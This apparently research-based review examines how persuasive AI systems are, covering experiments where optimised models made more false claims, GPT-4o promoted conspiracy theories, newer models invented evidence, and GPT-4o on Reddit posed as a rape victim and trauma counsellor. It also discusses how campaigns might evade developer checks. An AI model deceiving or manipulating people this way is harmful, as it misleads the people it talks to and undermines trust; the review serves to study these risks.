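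A test on people supports the persuasion result. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. Since this training raised the misrepresentation rate by only 0.3 percentage points, outright falsehoods can't explain much of the gain. The model probably learned a more appealing style, or exaggerations too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

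### More claims and more errors

Accuracy also fell in the large UK experiments on prompts and training, where the most persuasive prompt asked for high-quality facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims for the most persuasive models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, both in percentage points.

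| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 405B) | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The changes in persuasion in the last two rows could easily be chance.

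The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Better evidence is that, across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. A model asked for many facts probably runs out of those it can state reliably and adds claims that are only plausible.

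In the conditions chosen for maximum persuasion, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The AI also made about four times as many claims, so each conversation contained between six and seven false claims instead of about one, and about 15 true claims instead of five.

Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when they had the same training for conversation. Accuracy varied widely among the commercial models, which companies had trained in different ways, and GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than the much older GPT-3.5. Since developers' training can change accuracy this much, making a model more persuasive doesn't have to make it less accurate.

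### Whether listeners notice

In the contests with expert persuaders, people rated whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found that these ratings had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

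These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if someone replaced the false claims in a conversation with true ones. They do suggest that scores based on listeners' reactions would do little to reveal that an optimiser's messages had become less accurate. Asking listeners whether the AI seemed honest would not fix this.

Other evidence suggests that truth may have some advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 83% of trials and human persuaders in 65%. The AI's estimated odds of success were more than twice as high when it argued for a true claim, but the difference, based on only 140 observations, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a contrary 2025 finding by Danry and others that deliberately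 misleading explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

### Conspiracy theories and a rule to tell the truth

The best-known case of AI persuading people with facts is the 2024 study by Costello and others, in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Later checks of such conversations have found few falsehoods. But the same method might also persuade people to believe something false.

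Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran an experiment with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory. An automated check classified 91% of the participants' theories as false.

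The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. One had its safeguards removed, one was the standard model, and one was the standard model with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, and the share of relevant claims that were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims, for | False claims, against |
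|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Instructed to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

These changes are measured from each person's ratings before and after the conversation, without a control group. Earlier studies using this method found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something else.

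Without the accuracy instruction, AI was on average about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, though debunking produced more very large changes. With safeguards removed, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for the theory. But participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

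The accuracy instruction made no clear difference to debunking, but it cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds. Part of this drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it as it began to set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

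So sticking to the truth makes a persuader only a little less persuasive when the facts support its side, but much less persuasive when they don't. Most policy questions have true arguments on both sides, so the loss may be smaller there, but this experiment can't show that. It also didn't include people who already firmly believed or rejected a theory.

The remaining effect shows the limits of checking facts one by one, because a persuader can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to imply a connection. When the standard model promoted a theory, belief in it rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

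A prompt search could include a penalty for falsehoods. In the UK experiments, claims of all kinds added about 0.3 points of persuasion each. If false claims add the same amount, a larger penalty for each one would stop the search from gaining by adding them. The search could still gain by choosing true claims that mislead, and it would learn to exploit any errors in the fact-checker.

A fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, Grok 4 by 20.9 with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 with 89% false. The least truthful of the three was the least persuasive, although the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction, so belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently build a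 capable model that is hard to use for this purpose, at least with a simple prompt.

Two results from these experiments are more reassuring. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while the AIs that promoted a theory raised it by at most 9. A second AI conversation, which rebutted the false claims made by the model without safeguards, left belief 5.8 points lower than at the start. But these corrections came immediately and addressed exactly what the first AI had said, and someone running a real campaign would have no reason to arrange that.

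### Developers' limits

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if listeners can't screen out false claims, accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the models. Developers have tried to limit persuasion in different ways.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria for the framework, which covers risks of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

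On paper, a ban on political campaigning covers automated, personalised campaigns however persuasive the model is, so it could apply far below the framework's old "Critical" threshold for persuasion. Enforcing it is harder. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data when they tried to train GPT-4o mini on it, but they found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement. A prompt optimiser needs no training job, so a check on training data would miss it. OpenAI would have to recognise the campaign from its prompts and messages, which may look like ordinary requests for marketing text.

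OpenAI's rules also can't stop a campaign from using somebody else's model. The small Llama model that matched an earlier version of GPT-4o with a reward model's help can run on a laptop, where a developer can't monitor its use.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model had not reached it.

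Costello and colleagues later used the same model to raise belief in conspiracy theories by 16 points. The two results are compatible, because a short-term change in uncertain beliefs is far from severe harm. But together they show how much a model can manipulate people while remaining below the threshold.

A capability threshold also works poorly for a campaign that gains influence through volume. Millions of conversations might change an election even if each has a modest effect, so a test of individual conversations would have to estimate their combined effect. A campaign could also find better prompts after the developer finishes testing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the methods for measuring manipulation as limited and the standards as still at an early stage, so a result below the threshold is not strong evidence that a model is safe to use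 for persuasion.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to whoever sells or uses a system, whichever model it runs on. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if all of the following are true:

- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
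- it leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

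The ban would probably cover a system that poses as a doctor and persuades frightened patients to stop treatment. It probably would not cover a charity that sends each reader a truthful appeal tailored to their interests, because personalisation and automation are not banned in themselves. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a political campaign that mixes true and false claims. The campaign's messages may be deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, which is difficult if the result is a vote for a different party.

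A prompt search may produce deceptive techniques because they work, even if nobody asked for deception. The article covers distortion that is an effect but not an objective, yet it describes the techniques themselves as "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. Lawyers could argue about whether that includes a technique that was found by a program and that nobody examined.

An outsider would also find it hard to prove that the messages changed decisions, because an average effect does not identify the people who would otherwise have acted differently. The campaign's own records might help, since an optimiser that tests messages on randomly chosen people produces the evidence a regulator would need, including how far each version changed their behaviour and which versions the campaign kept. A campaign that optimised only against a simulated audience would have no such evidence about real people.

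## Whether the effects hold outside experiments

Most persuasion experiments would give a regulator limited help in showing that an AI campaign had changed people's decisions, because the researchers paid participants for their attention. A real campaign has to reach people, hold their attention, change their views, make the change last until it matters and get them to act on it, losing some of them at every step.

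### Getting people to reply

A growing number of US campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. The campaign gives the chatbot its website, speeches and press releases. Each voter gets a first text, and the chatbot answers anyone who replies. The table gives results that campaigns and vendors reported to CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*), KERA News (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026) and Wisconsin Public Radio.

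| Sender | Texts sent | People who replied or conversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Parsi, Democratic House candidate in West Virginia | 23,000 | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, a Democratic firm | over 3 million | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race | over 1.1 million | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

Nobody outside these organisations has checked the counts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told KERA News that 5 to 10% of people respond to texts. That fits his firm's totals only if most responses are requests to stop or other messages too short to count as conversations.

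Santalucia told KERA that 10 to 20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts, and told CBS News that the same share stay in the conversation for at least an hour. An hour of texting can include long gaps, so it may involve less attention than the 14-minute conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues paid for.

Phone calls seem to do worse. In DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, a congressional candidate in Ohio describes a 2024 trial in which an AI called almost 1,000 voters. Nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI.

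A Republican strategist told KERA that a person almost always writes the first text, which is the only message that reaches everybody. This looks like a missed opportunity for optimisation, because counting replies is quick and free. Detecting a rise in the reply rate from 1.7% to 2.0% takes about 30,000 texts per version by the rule of thumb for A/B tests, so a firm that sends 3 million texts could test 100 openings without recruiting anyone. However, replies are only a proxy, and maximising them might favour texts that make people angry.

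Vendors also collect the kind of record that an optimiser such as GEPA learns from. Convos, one of the chatbot suppliers, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Campaigns receive the scores and can read the conversations. But a single score measures how much a voter supports the candidate, not how much the chatbot changed that support. A search that used these scores would favour prompts that keep existing supporters talking.

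### Conversations during three elections

In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and others published experiments in *Nature* on whether a chatbot could sway voters during an actual campaign. The experiments took place around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens rated their support for the candidates from 0 to 100 and talked for a median of about six minutes to an AI that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

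CBS News reports that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) put the first figure at 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of political ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. AI could also shift voters' preferences in the Canadian and Polish experiments, according to PsyPost.

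An effect of 4 points is large for a presidential race, though much smaller than the 10 or more that AI achieved on UK policy questions. Voters probably had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris than of most policies. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk to it, whereas a campaign would have to find opposing voters who were willing to. The effects may not carry over to real political settings, according to the journal's press release on Nature Asia.

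A direct comparison with ads was less favourable to AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned about 5,200 people to talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration, watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watch an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. A second experiment of similar size compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The ads moved the average rating slightly more, and the two were level on the share of people who supported the policy.

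The *Nature* experiments compared AI with the results of earlier ad studies. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the chatbot and the ads on the same issues at the same time. However, their prompts may have made the chatbot less persuasive. Much of the advice in those prompts, such as listening actively and showing vulnerability, came from research on canvassing. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, deep canvassing was less persuasive than no strategy, so a prompt that told the chatbot to focus on information might have beaten the ads.

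The effects fade over time. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift in the *Nature* experiment remained when researchers contacted people again weeks later. In the immigration experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, almost exactly the same share as for the teacher's video. In the contests with expert persuaders, about 15% of the effect remained after ten months. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, although other campaigns will also be texting them then.

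### The covert experiment on Reddit

The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView avoided one weakness of these studies, because the people GPT-4o argued with did not know they were in an experiment. By Linch's account, GPT-4o was more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users.

The researchers tried generic replies and replies tailored to traits that another model had inferred from the poster's history. Their unpublished draft reports almost the same success rate for both. This fits the weak results for personalisation in paid experiments, although the traits here were guesses.

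Critics objected that the posters had never consented and that the model deceived them about painful subjects. Besides posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, it posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped the study after the backlash, so its results have not had the scrutiny that normally comes with publication and deserve less weight than those of the other experiments here.

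The setting was also less typical of real persuasion. People post on ChangeMyView to invite counterarguments, so the accounts never had to win their attention. Posters can mark a reply as having changed their view even if they concede only a small point, and nobody measured whether the changes lasted.

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults discussed one of eight real petitions with an AI for about seven minutes. The topics included nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind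 the petition.

In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had discussed something neutral. They also gave the organisation 8 pence more on average from a bonus. In the second experiment, with new prompts, the gain in signatures was 19.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other experiments on petitions and found that the AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing.

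The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three types of conversation, and across those 15 conditions the correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both figures are very imprecise because there were so few conditions: by a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, and the range is wider in the second.

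In the second experiment, the information prompt was among the best at changing opinions but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the other strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points, and helping people plan when and how they would act increased them by 21.2. In the first experiment, the information prompt got about as many signatures as prompts drawn from 200 that the researchers had generated at random.

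An optimiser that scored changes of opinion would probably have favoured the information prompt, even though it led to as many as 7.5 points fewer signatures than the best of the eight prompts. Much of the evidence on how AI persuades also measures opinion rather than action. The link between the number of claims and persuasion comes from ratings of agreement, and how much people felt they had learned predicted their change of opinion but not whether they signed.

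The likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters don't need more arguments, but they may need someone to ask them to sign and make it feel urgent or easy.

Signing a petition takes a minute and has few consequences, and the participants were paid for their attention. The experiments are good evidence that AI can turn agreement into a small action, but they did not test voting. All eight strategies worked fairly well, so Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle for a real campaign would be getting people to engage at all.

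### What a million texts could achieve

Multiplying the steps gives a rough idea of what a campaign could expect. The table does this for one million texts sent to win over an opponent's supporters.

| Step | Figure | Basis | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | assumed | 1,000,000 people |
| Have a conversation | 1.7% | reported by Parsi's campaign | 17,000 people |
| Stay long enough to hear the case | 15% | assumed, from Vector's 10 to 20% | 2,550 people |
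| Change their preference | 3.9 in 100 | assumed, from the 3.9-point shift in the US experiment | 99 people |
| Keep the new preference until election day | one third | assumed, from the same experiment's follow-up | 33 people |
| Vote | 60% | assumed | 20 votes |

The fourth step simplifies by treating a one-point shift on the support scale as one voter in 100 changing sides. The example also assumes that people who answer a campaign's text are as persuadable as paid participants. It ignores any effect of the first text on people who read it and don't reply.

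The third step may be too strict, because a short exchange could still change someone's mind. If all 17,000 people who had a conversation were affected as much as the experiment's participants, the result would be about 133 votes. An optimiser that doubled the persuasive effect or the reply rate would double either total.

Mobilising supporters might achieve more. If the conversations raised turnout by 2 percentage points among 17,000 people who already preferred the candidate, the campaign would gain 340 votes. This increase is again an assumption, because the petition experiments did not measure turnout.

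The cost per persuaded voter depends on who counts as persuaded. At an assumed 3 cents per text, the million texts cost $30,000, or $1,500 for each of the 20 votes and about $226 for each of the 133. In the more generous version, the cost falls to about $45 per person if we count all 663 people whose preference changed straight after a conversation, including those who later changed back or didn't vote.

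Simon cites an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. The estimate comes from a simulation by Chen and colleagues that uses what they call real-world parameters. Their chatbot was about as persuasive as ordinary ads, so the saving does not depend on superhuman persuasive ability. If a better prompt doubled the effect and the cost of exposure stayed the same, the cost per persuaded voter would halve.

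They also concluded that campaigns could scale up conventional methods much more easily. A low price per voter helps little once a campaign has run out of people to contact. In the example above, texting every voter in a district of 500,000 would win between 10 and 66 votes. Sending the text again would reach the people who had ignored it the first time.

### What the midterm results can reveal

Tadepalli makes the fullest case that AI persuasion failed in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the ads had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He adds that campaigns themselves acknowledged the ads were not very effective.

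The ads are a weak test of the superhuman view. An AI-generated ad is still a fixed video for a mass audience, and it usually replaces a conventional ad, so AI contributes only the difference between their effects. Based on Hewitt and colleagues' figures for the 2020 presidential race, replacing every ad with one two standard deviations better would gain 0.6 points in surveys but only about 0.006 points on air, which is too small to detect in an election result.

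Larger effects could also go unnoticed. Suppose an analyst compares races where one side used AI heavily with races where neither side did, and the SD of poll errors across races is 3 points (an assumed figure). By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a 1-point effect takes 144 races in each group, a 2-point effect 36, and a 4-point effect 9. Only a few dozen House races are competitive in a typical year. Campaigns with little chance of winning may also be more willing to experiment with AI, which would make it look less effective than it is.

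So the results are reasonable evidence against a swing of four points or more towards the side that used AI, but they provide very little evidence for or against a swing of one point, which is enough to decide a close race.

The low reply rate makes it hard to judge the chatbots' persuasiveness from election results. A chatbot that converted everyone it talked to would still have won over at most 1.7% of the voters whom Parsi's campaign texted, so the results would look much the same whether it was excellent or useless in conversation. Tadepalli can fairly reply that getting people's attention is part of persuasion, and that a superhuman persuader would have written a first text that people answered. But people wrote most of the first texts, so the midterms did not test that either.

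Rival campaigns might also have cancelled each other out. If AI moved 1 point of the vote towards one party and 0.9 points towards the other, the result would shift by only 0.1 points. This is a poor explanation for the ads, because one party bought nearly all of them. It is more plausible for text conversations, since Vector and Defend Our Courts work for the Democratic side and experts told KERA News that Republicans have been adapting to AI faster.

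Many campaigns had barely started using the technology, which is perhaps the simplest explanation. In a survey by the political consultants' association AAPC (2026), 57% of respondents used AI daily, but mostly for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of 100 when KERA reported on it in July. In the 2024 elections, the Social Science Research Council found three presidential campaigns that had offered voters a chatbot version of the candidate. All three candidates lost, but they were long shots, so their defeats are not evidence of whether the chatbots worked.

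### Covert influence operations

Tadepalli finds that governments running covert influence operations have achieved little with persuasive AI, though their strong motives and few scruples should make them early users. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

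That report dates from 2024, and the operations it covers mostly produced posts and comments rather than the long conversations that work best in experiments. Newer operations may be different. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including one from Anthropic in September 2026, that campaigns and covert operations now use AI for conversations with members of the public. They don't say whether those conversations worked.

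A developer's reports can cover only the operations it catches. An operation that ran an open model on its own computers would not appear in them, and a successful one would try not to look like a campaign. The Breakout Scale also depends on visible spread, so it could miss an operation that persuaded people in private messages. Members of the Reddit forum learned about the Zurich experiment because the researchers told the moderators, which a hostile government would not have done.

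An operation that reaches millions of people is much harder to hide than a small one. Somebody would notice the accounts, save the messages or leak the plan, and platforms look for accounts that behave alike. The lack of known successes is therefore good evidence against influence that is both large and widespread. A few hundred private conversations with officials, journalists or party members might leave no public trace, but that is not evidence that any have taken place. People who hold the superhuman view worry most about influence of this kind.

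### Small effects, many times

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a small effect can matter if it is cheap and happens often. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect of the first. If every conversation works equally well, and the same share of the total effect survives until the next one, the effect grows towards a limit:

long-run effect = d / (1 − k)

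where d is the shift from one conversation and k is the share of the effect that remains when the next one begins. Suppose people have a conversation every month, each one moves them by 3.9 points and a third of the effect survives the month. Straight after each conversation, the total shift approaches 3.9 / (1 − 1/3), or about 5.9 points, and by the next one it falls back to about 2. On these assumptions, repetition mainly keeps the effect from disappearing. If people tired of the arguments, it would do less.

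A campaign's chatbot would struggle to get people to talk to it every month. Convos's co-founder told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who has received one of its texts can reply at any time for the rest of the campaign. But so far, about 99 in 100 recipients have not replied.

People already consult general-purpose assistants regularly, without anyone texting them first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the 2026 midterms may be the first US elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. The newspaper describes one voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude gave her links to voter guides and described the races, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a rival on the city council. She had asked for help, so this was hardly manipulation, but she received the advice while she was deciding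 how to vote.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of voters asked an assistant about an election and its answers moved them by an average of 2 points towards one candidate. The average shift across the electorate would be 0.2 points, about 60 times what the text campaign in the table achieved per person contacted. A rival campaign could not easily offset this shift by buying the same technology, because the company that runs the assistant controls its answers.

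Such a lean would be too small to show up in polls or election results. Researchers could still find it by asking the assistant the same questions about each candidate and comparing the answers, as long as it treats researchers like other users. If it adapted its advice to what it remembered about each user, researchers would also need to see real conversations, which only the company and its users have.
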